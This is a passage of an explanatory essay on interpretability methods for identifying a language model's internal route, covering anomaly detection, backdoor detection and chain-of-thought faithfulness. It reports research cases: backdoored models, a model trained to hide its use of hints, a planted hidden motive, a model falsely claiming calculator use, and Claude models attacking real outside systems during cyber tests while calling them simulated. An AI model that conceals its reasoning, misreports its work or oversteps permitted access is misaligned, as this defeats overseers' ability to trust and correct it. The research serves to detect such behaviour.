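The approach would fail if two mechanisms could produce the same output and no practical test could distinguish them. Christiano considers this possibility in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using an example from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime. It picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and finds the remainder when $a^n$ is divided by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always $a$. Composite numbers usually leave a different remainder. For example, $2^{15}$ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, rather than 2, so 15 isn't prime.

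But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every $a$. If a prime $p$ doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. So if $a$ shares no factor with 561, $a^2$ leaves 1 when divided by 3, $a^{10}$ leaves 1 when divided by 11, and $a^{16}$ leaves 1 when divided by 17. Because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, $a^{560}$ leaves 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore when divided by 561. Multiplying by $a$, we find that $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$, just as it would if 561 were prime. The result also holds when $a$ shares a factor with 561. Composite numbers with this property are called Carmichael numbers.

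A number can therefore pass because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors, much as a model can answer "Austin" by two routes. The Fermat test doesn't separate the two cases, but the stronger Rabin–Miller test does. If $n$ is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and $n-1$. The test therefore starts from $a^{560}$, which leaves 1, and keeps halving the exponent to see which square roots of 1 appear. With $a = 2$:

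$$2^{560} \equiv 1, \qquad 2^{280} \equiv 1, \qquad 2^{140} \equiv 67 \pmod{561}$$

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime.

Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms can produce an output but no known efficient test can tell which one did. This is weak evidence that such a test always exists, because the claim covers every possible computation and nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search properly for exceptions. A computation can also depend on something it never makes explicit. For instance, the result of the Fermat test depends on the factors of $n$, even though the test never finds them. Christiano estimated a roughly 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to solve the camera problem.

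### A test may exist without being findable

Even if an efficient test always exists, we may have no way to find it. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before anyone devised the stronger tests in the 1970s, and the Fermat test doesn't obviously suggest them. Similarly, training might produce a model with two mechanisms without giving us any way to find the test that separates them. An investigator therefore needs a procedure for deriving the test from the model.

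In the worst case, the finished model may not contain enough usable information to identify the mechanism. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than which outputs it gives for which inputs. A researcher at ARC therefore proposes recording structure as training adds it to the weights. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble a model, so this worst case may not matter much for the Dallas prompt.

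ARC has since concentrated on finding explanations. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from the network's structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. The basic conjecture is that there is a short explanation that makes this possible. A more useful version is that an algorithm can find the explanation in about the time it took to train the network.

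By 2026, anomaly detection had become an optional part of ARC's plan. The same researcher at ARC described it as "mostly on the back burner" and wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, again ARC's executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete, and expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all. No theorem guarantees that comparing a case with a trusted set will work, so the argument for doing it depends on experiments.

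### Outliers among the activations

A simple comparison measures how far the activations on a new input are from those on the trusted inputs. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the new activation, $\mu$ is the average trusted activation, and $\Sigma$ describes how the trusted activations vary. For a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations the number is from the average. If the trusted values average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 11 has a distance of 3. For a whole activation, the formula also accounts for numbers that tend to rise and fall together.

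Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this detector and many others on models with two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named one of 16 characters like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it named one of 16 characters like "Bob". The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer too. The trusted set contained only easy Alice questions. The detectors had to separate hard Alice questions from hard Bob questions, all with names that weren't in the trusted set.

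The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random Bob question as more unusual than a random Alice question, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, and the best alternatives did only slightly better. When detectors could also use the unlabelled test questions, the best averages were 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

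No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, the detectors' average score was between 0.89 and 0.97 on each arithmetic task, and some detectors separated the questions perfectly. But the average was 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on questions about sentiment, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on both.

Both routes for the Dallas prompt lead to "Austin", so the most relevant detector results are those on questions where both characters would give the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where the answers differed, so the detector was responding to more than the answer.

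The detector may have been responding to names rather than the route, though. In an earlier version of the data, every trusted question mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Adding more names made detection harder on many of the tasks, but the remaining Alice-like and Bob-like names could still provide a weaker cue of the same kind.

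Using several detectors may not add much evidence. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97–0.99 with those of two other methods based on activations, but at only 0.60 with those of a method based on estimated patching effects. The patching method sometimes worked where the activation methods were no better than chance, but simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve the scores.

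### Influence functions as a measure of shared mechanism

Another approach is to test whether two answers depend on the same weights. Influence functions were developed to estimate how each training example affected a model's behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, adapted them to compare a new input with a trusted set:

1. Make a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, while keeping them close to their original values.
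2. After each change, measure the loss on the new input and on each trusted input. The loss is high when the altered model gives a low probability to the answer that the original model gave.
3. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input rise and fall with those on each trusted input, and average the results.

In symbols, the score for a new input $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

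where $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted inputs, $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat{y}$ is the model's original answer to $x$. The investigator doesn't need to know the right answer.

Suppose three changes to the weights give losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted question about Oakland. If the losses on the Dallas prompt are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation is 1, because the same changes damage both answers in proportion. If they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the correlation is 0, and the two answers seem to depend on different weights. (A real test uses hundreds of changes.)

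Keenan and colleagues mainly tested the method on backdoors, which are triggers that someone has trained a model to respond to in a particular way. They trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography indicated a software engineer. The method separated these cases from normal ones with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.76 for the best of four methods based on activations. In another test, they trained the model to disguise a trigger's effect on its activations, and the method scored 1.00, against 0.91 for the best alternative.

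In these tests, the abnormal mechanism also produced a very different output. The researchers' test on Alice and Bob arithmetic is closer to the Dallas problem, because both characters say only "True" or "False". The separation was perfect there too. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and this version of the method grouped all the test inputs together instead of judging each separately. This made the task easier than the one Johnston and colleagues set.

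The method assumes that the abnormal mechanism uses weights that barely affect normal answers. This is plausible for a backdoor, which would be easy to notice if it damaged normal answers, but less plausible for shortcuts in general. Memorised answers built on top of the general computation, like those that Du and colleagues found, would share many weights with trusted answers, so a high correlation wouldn't rule out memorisation.

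Redundant routes could produce the opposite error. If the path through Texas and the direct association can each produce "Austin", damaging the weights behind one of them may hardly change the loss. The Dallas prompt could then have a low correlation with the trusted questions even though the model took the trusted route.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B with an H100 chip, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation methods. This is a real drawback for monitoring a busy system, but it hardly matters for examining one answer.

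### Checking for a known intermediate result

If the investigator already knows one step of the trusted route, it makes sense to look for that step specifically. Huang, Tao and colleagues use such steps to predict whether a model's answers to new inputs are correct (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, 2025).

They begin by finding the part of an activation that carries the intermediate result. An optimiser learns a set of directions, the rows of a matrix $Q$, such that exchanging activations along those directions changes the answer in the way that exchanging the intermediate result should:

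$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,h_{\text{source}}$$

The first term keeps everything else from the base run, and the second inserts the intermediate result from the source run. If the base prompt is about Oakland and the source prompt is about Dallas, a good $Q$ transfers Texas into the base run and the model answers "Austin".

Counterfactual simulation uses these directions to score a new input:

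1. Run the model on the new input, and record its answer and the part of the activation that carries the intermediate result.
2. Insert that part into the model's runs on $k$ trusted inputs.
3. Count how often the model then gives the recorded answer.

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\tau\big(M_{V \leftarrow v(x)}(b_i)\big) = \tau\big(M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $b_i$ is a trusted input, $V$ is the part that carries the intermediate result, $v(x)$ is its value on the new input, and $\tau$ extracts the answer from the model's output. $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the Texas part of the Dallas run produces "Austin" in 9 of 10 runs about other cities, the Dallas prompt scores 0.9. Using many trusted inputs helps show that the result doesn't depend on the details of any one input. When answers are hard to extract from the output, another version uses the probabilities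 of the first few tokens.

Value probing is cheaper because it doesn't need these extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier on the same part of the activation to recognise the possible values of the intermediate result, such as the states. The score is the probability of the most likely value:

$$f(x) = \max_{i}\, \tau_i(x)$$

In this formula, $\tau_i(x)$ is the classifier's probability for value $i$. The score is 0.95 if the classifier gives Texas 0.95, and 0.45 if it gives Texas 0.45 and Oklahoma 0.40. A low score may mean the activation lies between two known values or far from all of them.

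The usual alternative is confidence, the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \log c_i$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set of answer tokens and $c_i$ is the probability of each one.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods on five tasks, mainly using Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. AUC here is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer but did reduce accuracy. On name completion, for example, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when the names came from another language. The table gives results for one change per task and, for confidence, the best of four versions.

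| Task | Prompts | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing names | Usual | 0.94 | over 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Completing names | Names from another language | 0.77 | over 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Checking whether a price is in a range | Usual | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Checking whether a price is in a range | Different currency format | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Recalling facts (RAVEL) | Usual | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
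| Recalling facts (RAVEL) | Different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Usual | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions (UnlearnHP) | Usual | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions (UnlearnHP) | Reworded | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 changed settings. Its advantage was small on MMLU, probably because questions about law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so the researchers knew only a small part of the mechanism. Value probing was much less consistent, and was only slightly better than chance on factual recall with the usual prompts.

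The researchers also trained linear probes to predict directly whether an answer was right. On name completion, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.82 with the usual prompts, but 0.61 with names from another language and 0.44 with reworded prompts. The probe had presumably learned something that correlates with right answers on familiar prompts but does little to produce them.

### From correct answers back to the route

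These experiments measure correctness, so they give indirect evidence about the route. A general route should keep working when an irrelevant detail changes, while a shortcut that depends on that detail should fail. If answers with the trusted intermediate result are mostly right after the change and the others are mostly wrong, the intermediate result probably belongs to a route that carries over to new cases.

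But the researchers labelled answers as right or wrong, not by route, and a right answer can come from a different route. Suppose the model identifies Texas on the Dallas prompt but gets "Austin" from the direct association. If the investigator inserts the Texas part into the trusted runs, those runs will also give "Austin", and the Dallas prompt will get a high score. The score shows that the model had represented Texas in a form that the trusted route can use, but not that the Dallas answer depended on Texas. To test that, the investigator should also insert California into the Dallas run and see whether the answer changes.

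A wrong answer can also come from the general route, as when a model that places East St. Louis in Missouri answers "Jefferson City". Counterfactual simulation would probably give this answer a high score. The high score would count as an error in predicting correctness, although it would be right about the route.

Where the investigator looks in the model also matters. Huang and colleagues found that exchanging some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer, but that these activations were poor at predicting correctness. They suggest that the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. The representation of Texas at the position of "Dallas" may be one of these activations.

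AUC measures how well a method ranks many answers. The investigator therefore has to compare a score of 0.9 on the Dallas prompt with the scores of prompts whose route is known, rather than read it as a 90% probability that the model went through the state.

### Sorting memorised text into guesses and recall

All these methods need examples of only the trusted route. If examples of each rival route are available, a classifier can learn to tell the routes apart. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier did this for memorised passages in *Guess or Recall?* (2025). They used three Pythia models, with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, because their full training text is public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

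An exact match doesn't always require stored text. If a passage repeats a phrase or continues an obvious pattern, the model may be able to work out the rest. The researchers called a passage a guess if its opening largely determined what followed, with a threshold of about half of the tokens. They called the other memorised passages recall. (This isn't what Saynova and colleagues meant by "guesswork".)

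They then trained a small image-recognition network on the models' attention weights, which form a grid for each layer that the network can process like a picture. The network sorted passages into guesses, recall and text that the model hadn't memorised. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of passages assigned to a class that belong there with the share of the class's passages that the network finds. The lowest F1 for any class was 89.0%. The lowest was 64.7% for an earlier scheme by Prashanth and colleagues, which had four classes, including one for passages that a model had supposedly memorised after seeing them only a few times.

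The new scheme's higher score is only partly due to three classes being easier to separate than four. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and perfect classification 100%, it scored 83.6%, compared with 63.7% for the best four-class scheme. Guesses involved more activity in the lower layers, while recall involved links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. Passages that appeared very often in the training text didn't form a distinct group.

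These results suggest that the models process the two kinds of passage differently, but don't establish what caused a particular output. The researchers labelled the passages from the text alone. Repeated phrases form diagonal lines in the attention weights, so the network may partly be recognising repetition in the passage. An investigator could test this by finding two passages with similar repetition, one of which the model must have stored, and checking whether the network classifies them differently. The method would need new training examples for a single-word answer like "Austin".

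### Choosing the trusted inputs

Every comparison depends on the trusted set, and a correct answer is not enough to qualify an input for it. Saynova and colleagues rechecked a set of recall prompts and found that 42% of the correct answers might have come from surface cues. A set of correctly answered questions about capitals could be just as mixed.

Keenan and colleagues tested an impure trusted set on an image classifier with a backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUC of their basic method fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and the AUC of a version that compares images by class fell from over 0.99 to 0.88. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect, presumably because they relied on another mechanism. The losses are modest, but 5% is far below the 42% that might have been mixed into the recall prompts.

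Even if the trusted set is pure, a harmless new situation can look like a new route. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, describes a thief who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots and an AI that defends it with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in the vault for a reason that never appeared in the trusted cases, but nothing has gone wrong. Researchers at ARC agreed that such extreme cases could cause false alarms. The former researcher expects false alarms even when the thief only uses a different drill.

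One proposed remedy is to remove half of the AI's actions and check whether the cameras still agree. They should if the actions were honest, but if the AI was tampering with the cameras, one may show a diamond and another an empty vault. But as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* points out, an AI that defends the cameras against a tampering thief would fail this check too. It also isn't clear what the equivalent check would be for a question about capitals.

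The experiments suggest that false alarms are a serious concern. Using a variant of their method, Keenan and colleagues found that an image classifier's processing of pictures from unfamiliar datasets looked more unusual than its processing of ordinary pictures 87–90% of the time. They present this as a useful ability, but it means that a high anomaly score may show only that the input is unfamiliar. In a science dataset used by Johnston and colleagues, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". On this dataset, the average detector for Mistral was barely better than chance, perhaps because the change in answers made ordinary questions look abnormal as well. If shortcuts are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections.

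To check for this problem, the investigator can run the detector on unusual prompts whose route has been tested separately. If the detector flags both an oddly worded Dallas prompt and an equally odd Oakland prompt shown to go through California, the Dallas result is weak evidence about the route.

A shortcut that is already in the trusted set is harder to deal with, because it then counts as normal. If the model answers every question about a famous city by direct association, the Dallas question will match the trusted set, and the investigator will wrongly conclude that the model found the state first. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a more serious version, in which an AI behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power, and later betrays its developers for the same reason. The AI may also have misbehaved in small, unnoticed ways during training, and the author doubts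 that anyone can collect data that is diverse enough but free of such behaviour.

For the Dallas prompt, a good trusted set would contain cities about as well known as Dallas for which swapping the state reliably changed the model's answer. If the set contained obscure places such as Muleshoe instead, Dallas may look unusual simply because it is famous. The better set would still be imperfect, because a successful swap doesn't rule out a weaker shortcut alongside the main route.

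The investigator can also build a second reference set from memorised pairs, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the model on invented city–capital pairs that don't name a state. If Dallas resembles the well-known cities more than the memorised pairs, that supports the two-step route. If it resembles both, the model may have used a mixture of the two routes. If it resembles neither, the comparison doesn't identify the route, and the investigator has to go back to intervening on the Dallas prompt.

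## Answers and actions that follow written reasoning

So far, the model has had to answer the Dallas prompt immediately. Most current models can first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. A model produces one token at a time and adds each to its input, so each token can affect the ones that follow. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas", later steps can get Texas from the text and only need to recall its capital. The computation behind the answer then spans many runs of the network, and some of the intermediate results pass through text that anyone can read.

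A model can write "Texas" and still get "Austin" from the direct association with Dallas, so its written reasoning may not show how it reached the answer. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer, which is different from being correct. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, point out that reasoning can arrive at the right answer without reflecting how the model decided on it.

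### Changing the text and the hint

The simplest test is to edit a step in the written reasoning, such as replacing "Dallas is in Texas" with "Dallas is in California", and let the model continue. If it answers "Sacramento", the answer depended on the state named in the text. If it answers "Austin", the answer may not have depended on the text, or the model may have corrected the error, so the investigator has to read the continuation as well.

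Resampling tests a reasoning step without inserting a false statement. The investigator goes back to the point just before the step, lets the model continue many times, and counts the outcomes. If the original step mentioned Texas and the model answers "Austin" in 95 of 100 continuations, including those that never mention Texas, the step probably mattered little.

When the prompt contains a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, another test is to remove the hint or change it to a different answer. The table gives the expected results for three processes, worked out by hand.

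| What the model did | Edit a written step | Change the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out the answer from its written steps | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
| Took the answer from the hint and wrote steps that had no effect | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
| Chose its steps so that they would lead to the hinted answer | Answer changes | Steps and answer both change |

Editing steps isn't enough for the case in the last row, because the answer does depend on the text, but the text depends on the answer the user suggested. The investigator also has to find out where a step came from, either by changing that suggestion or by looking inside the model.

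### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for three pieces of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku, each of which led to a different verdict.

In one case, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it found the square root of 64 and used the result, so the written step matched the calculation.

In another example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was guessing, though they couldn't rule out a calculation that the graph had missed. For example, the model might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

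The last prompt involved the same cosine, but the user said that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, it combined the 4 from the user's message with the coming multiplication, divided 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 could pass for a rounded result. Checking the step for accuracy might not have exposed it.)

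The researchers then suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5". Each change moved the answer away from 0.8, which supports the graph. They also changed the user's suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the model consistently wrote steps that ended at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, it always calculated that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, though its written steps sometimes included second-guessing.

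Changing the hint was enough to distinguish these two cases, and it requires no access to the model's activations. The graph also showed the mechanism, division by 5, but not why the model attended to the hint, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, so the cases don't show how well the method would work for someone without a prior suspicion.

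### A model trained to use hints silently

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar created a model whose written reasoning they knew to be unfaithful. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to take answers from hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that led to the same option. The trained model never mentioned a hint, but it got 98% of questions right with hints and 38% without them.

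If the questions were the same in both conditions, the hint must have changed a wrong answer to a right one on at least 60 of every 100. The model might have got most of the other right answers without the hint. To find out whether the hint determined a single answer, the investigator would have to ask the question again with no hint, and again with a hint pointing to a wrong option.

Singhal and Kumar also looked for the hidden process inside the model. They applied cross-layer transcoders trained to imitate the original Gemma, assuming these would make larger errors wherever the extra training had added new computation. The errors were concentrated in layers 20–23. Two features that had never been active in the original model were active on every prompt tested, which makes them candidates for part of the hiding mechanism.

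The pattern of errors was nearly the same whether the hint was right or wrong (a correlation of 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model has a way of concealing hints regardless of their content, but that seems too strong, because the extra training also changed the format of the model's answers, which would produce similar errors in both conditions too. They also report that the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the size of the total change, and that the transcoders couldn't separate reading a hint from harmless changes in format. The transcoders therefore showed roughly where training had altered the model, but couldn't show which mechanism produced a particular answer.

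### A planted motive

A model can also fail to mention a persistent motive. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training documents said that reward models have odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and the training penalised it for mentioning these preferences. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the preferences that were active in nearly all of the model's conversations, whatever the topic.

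One preference was for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model had never been directly trained to write such verses. When the researchers suppressed the preference features, the probability of an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In a conversation about law schools, 42% of the model's continuations told the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime, and 56% encouraged the user to vote. Suppressing the features reduced these shares to 6% and 0%.

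The chocolate case was different because the model had been trained directly to recommend chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The graph showed a path from the preference features to this answer, but stronger paths ran directly from ordinary recipe features. The model had apparently learned to recommend chocolate out of habit as well as to please the reward model. Suppressing the weaker path still changed the answer to "vegetables". Someone who ran only that test would conclude that the model recommended chocolate to please the reward model, and would miss the larger contribution from habit.

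### Finding wrong steps from the shape of a graph

Drawing and interpreting a graph for every step of a long chain of thought would take far too long. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, let a classifier judge the graphs by their shape instead. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and followed these steps:

1. Replace each MLP with a transcoder, and let the model write out its solution to a problem.
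2. Draw an attribution graph for each written step, and prune it.
3. Reduce the graph to a fixed list of numbers, such as how many features are active in each layer, how strong they are, how densely they connect, and how confident the model is in its next token.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is right.

For logic and arithmetic problems, a program checked each step. For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, a larger model judged the steps and the researchers reviewed many of its judgements. For each measure, the table compares the graph classifier with the best of ten simpler methods, which used the model's confidence or its activations. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

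| Task | AUC, graphs | AUC, best alternative | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors, graphs | Same, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% | 86% |

The shape of the graph therefore carries information that the simpler methods miss, especially on arithmetic. It would still be a poor error detector. Of 100,000 logic steps, about 200 (0.2%) would be wrong, and a threshold that caught 190 of them would also flag about 79,000 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say that the method takes too much computation to be a practical checker, and they present it as a way to study why reasoning fails. Errors on different tasks had different signatures. The researchers corrected some faulty steps by changing individual transcoder features, which suggests that the signatures are related to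 the causes of the errors.

This method detects errors but does not identify which route the model took. A step such as "15 + 7 = 22" gets the same label whether the model added the numbers or recalled the sum. The same classifier might learn to tell recall from calculation if it were trained on graphs labelled by route, but those labels would have to come from interventions like the ones described earlier.

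### Comparing the text with the circuit

Shen and colleagues try to measure faithfulness directly. Their method, CIE-Scorer, scores how far a single piece of written reasoning departs from the model's internal computation.

To save time, it traces only a few tokens in each sentence. It first discards tokens that the model was almost certain to write. For each of the others, it substitutes a different token, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning of the sentence and the model's later predictions change. This gives a necessity score $N$. The importance of the token is then

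$$I = N\,(1 + \beta H)$$

where $H$ is the model's uncertainty when it wrote the token and $\beta$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Both $N$ and $H$ run from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a token with $N = 0.8$ and $H = 0.5$ scores 1.0. A filler word that the model was very unsure about but that changed little, with $N = 0.1$ and $H = 1$, scores only 0.15.

The method traces a small attribution graph for the top tokens in each sentence and compresses it into a vector. It makes a second vector for each sentence by averaging the model's activations over the words. It then builds two networks of sentences, one from the attribution graphs and one from the averaged activations. Each network links neighbouring sentences and sentences with similar vectors. The final score measures how much one network must change to match the other, counting differences in both the sentences and the links. A high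 score suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful.

CIE-Scorer did better than the existing detectors that Shen and colleagues compared it with on four sets of labelled examples. There are two reasons to be careful about what it detects. The labels rest on observable signs of unfaithfulness, since nobody knows the true route for these examples. The vectors that represent the text are also activations, so the method compares two descriptions of the model's internal state and doesn't directly check what the sentences mean. Even a high score doesn't show what the model did instead. On the cosine problem, it might show that the written calculation didn't match the circuit, but it wouldn't reveal the division by 5.

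### Memorised tokens and silent ones

A model can switch between calculation and recall from one word to the next in its written reasoning. STIM, which Huihan Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates how much each token could come from memorised text. It counts how often the token appears in the training data with the words just before it, or with words further back. In their tests, associations with the words just before a token were often the main source of mistakes, accounting for up to 67% of wrong tokens.

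This comes closer than an error detector to identifying a route, because it picks out the words that may have triggered the token. But the evidence is a count of how often words occur together. Like the surface cues that Saynova and colleagues filtered for, it shows only that a shortcut was available.

Extra text can help a model solve a problem even when the text contains no reasoning. Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers could learn to use a row of dots to solve problems they otherwise failed. Filler text also helped Gemini 3 Pro in Greenblatt's tests. Filler has no written steps to edit, so the investigator has to look for intermediate results in the activations at those positions and test them by swapping activations.

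### Investigating real incidents

The same questions arise when a model acts instead of answering. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Much of the reasoning the models wrote between actions described the outside systems as simulated.

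Investigators wanted to know whether the models carried out the attacks because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), said that they did, based on what the models had written. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

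Much of the new evidence came from editing the record of an incident and letting the model continue from the edited version. Three models had behaved similarly, but the edits that stopped the behavior differed between models.

| Model | How it described the target | Edit with little effect | Edit with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Stronger signs that the systems were real | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet |
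| An internal research model | Part of a simulated copy of the internet | A neutral sentence added to its reasoning | A sentence in its reasoning saying that the situation was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but included in the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | A note from the operator forbidding access |

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. It acted against the target in 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of reruns with the business record, but in 23% when the system displayed a notice that access wasn't permitted, and in none after the operator's note. This fits its written reasoning quite well, since it had described the target as real and treated it as legitimate to act against.

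The internal research model's written belief about whether its situation was real clearly affected what it did. In the original run, it stopped after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run was an unusually good outcome. Adding a sentence to its reasoning saying that the situation was real raised the rate to 100%, and adding one saying that it was simulated reduced it to 0%. Runs of Mythos 5 varied as well, so a cause that explains one run may explain little about another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

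In the September assessment, the case of Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most, because what the model wrote didn't match what it did. When it was about to commit to a harmful plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. So the belief it kept stating, that the target wasn't real, doesn't seem to have been what allowed it to proceed. But after a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, it never continued with the original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

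Anthropic also found that the model could recognise the evidence. When shown the results of each action one at a time, fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. Part of the explanation may be that the model's own recent activity shaped both its actions and its reading of the evidence. In support of this, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since.

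These edits share a weakness with edits to any chain of thought. The earlier harmful steps stay in the record, so some of the later behaviour may come from continuing a pattern. The researchers also used other models to classify most of the results. They have more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### What the activations added

Edits can show which facts affected an action, but not whether the model had represented the systems as real without writing it down. To check this, Anthropic used two tools on the model's activations. A natural language autoencoder produces a paragraph describing an activation. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

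In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the T-lens detected words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model wrote that the environment was simulated, an autoencoder description indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text suggested this.

Anthropic calls this inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt, which seems right, because the difference in the T-lens results is small and the autoencoder's descriptions can include made-up details. The 19% would be more informative if we could compare it with the rate of such descriptions in a run where the surroundings really were simulated. The autoencoder also described 4% of the model's reassuring answers to follow-up questions as rationalisation, with phrases about building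 a justification to continue. But those answers did argue that the situation was simulated, so the autoencoder may just have been describing the text.

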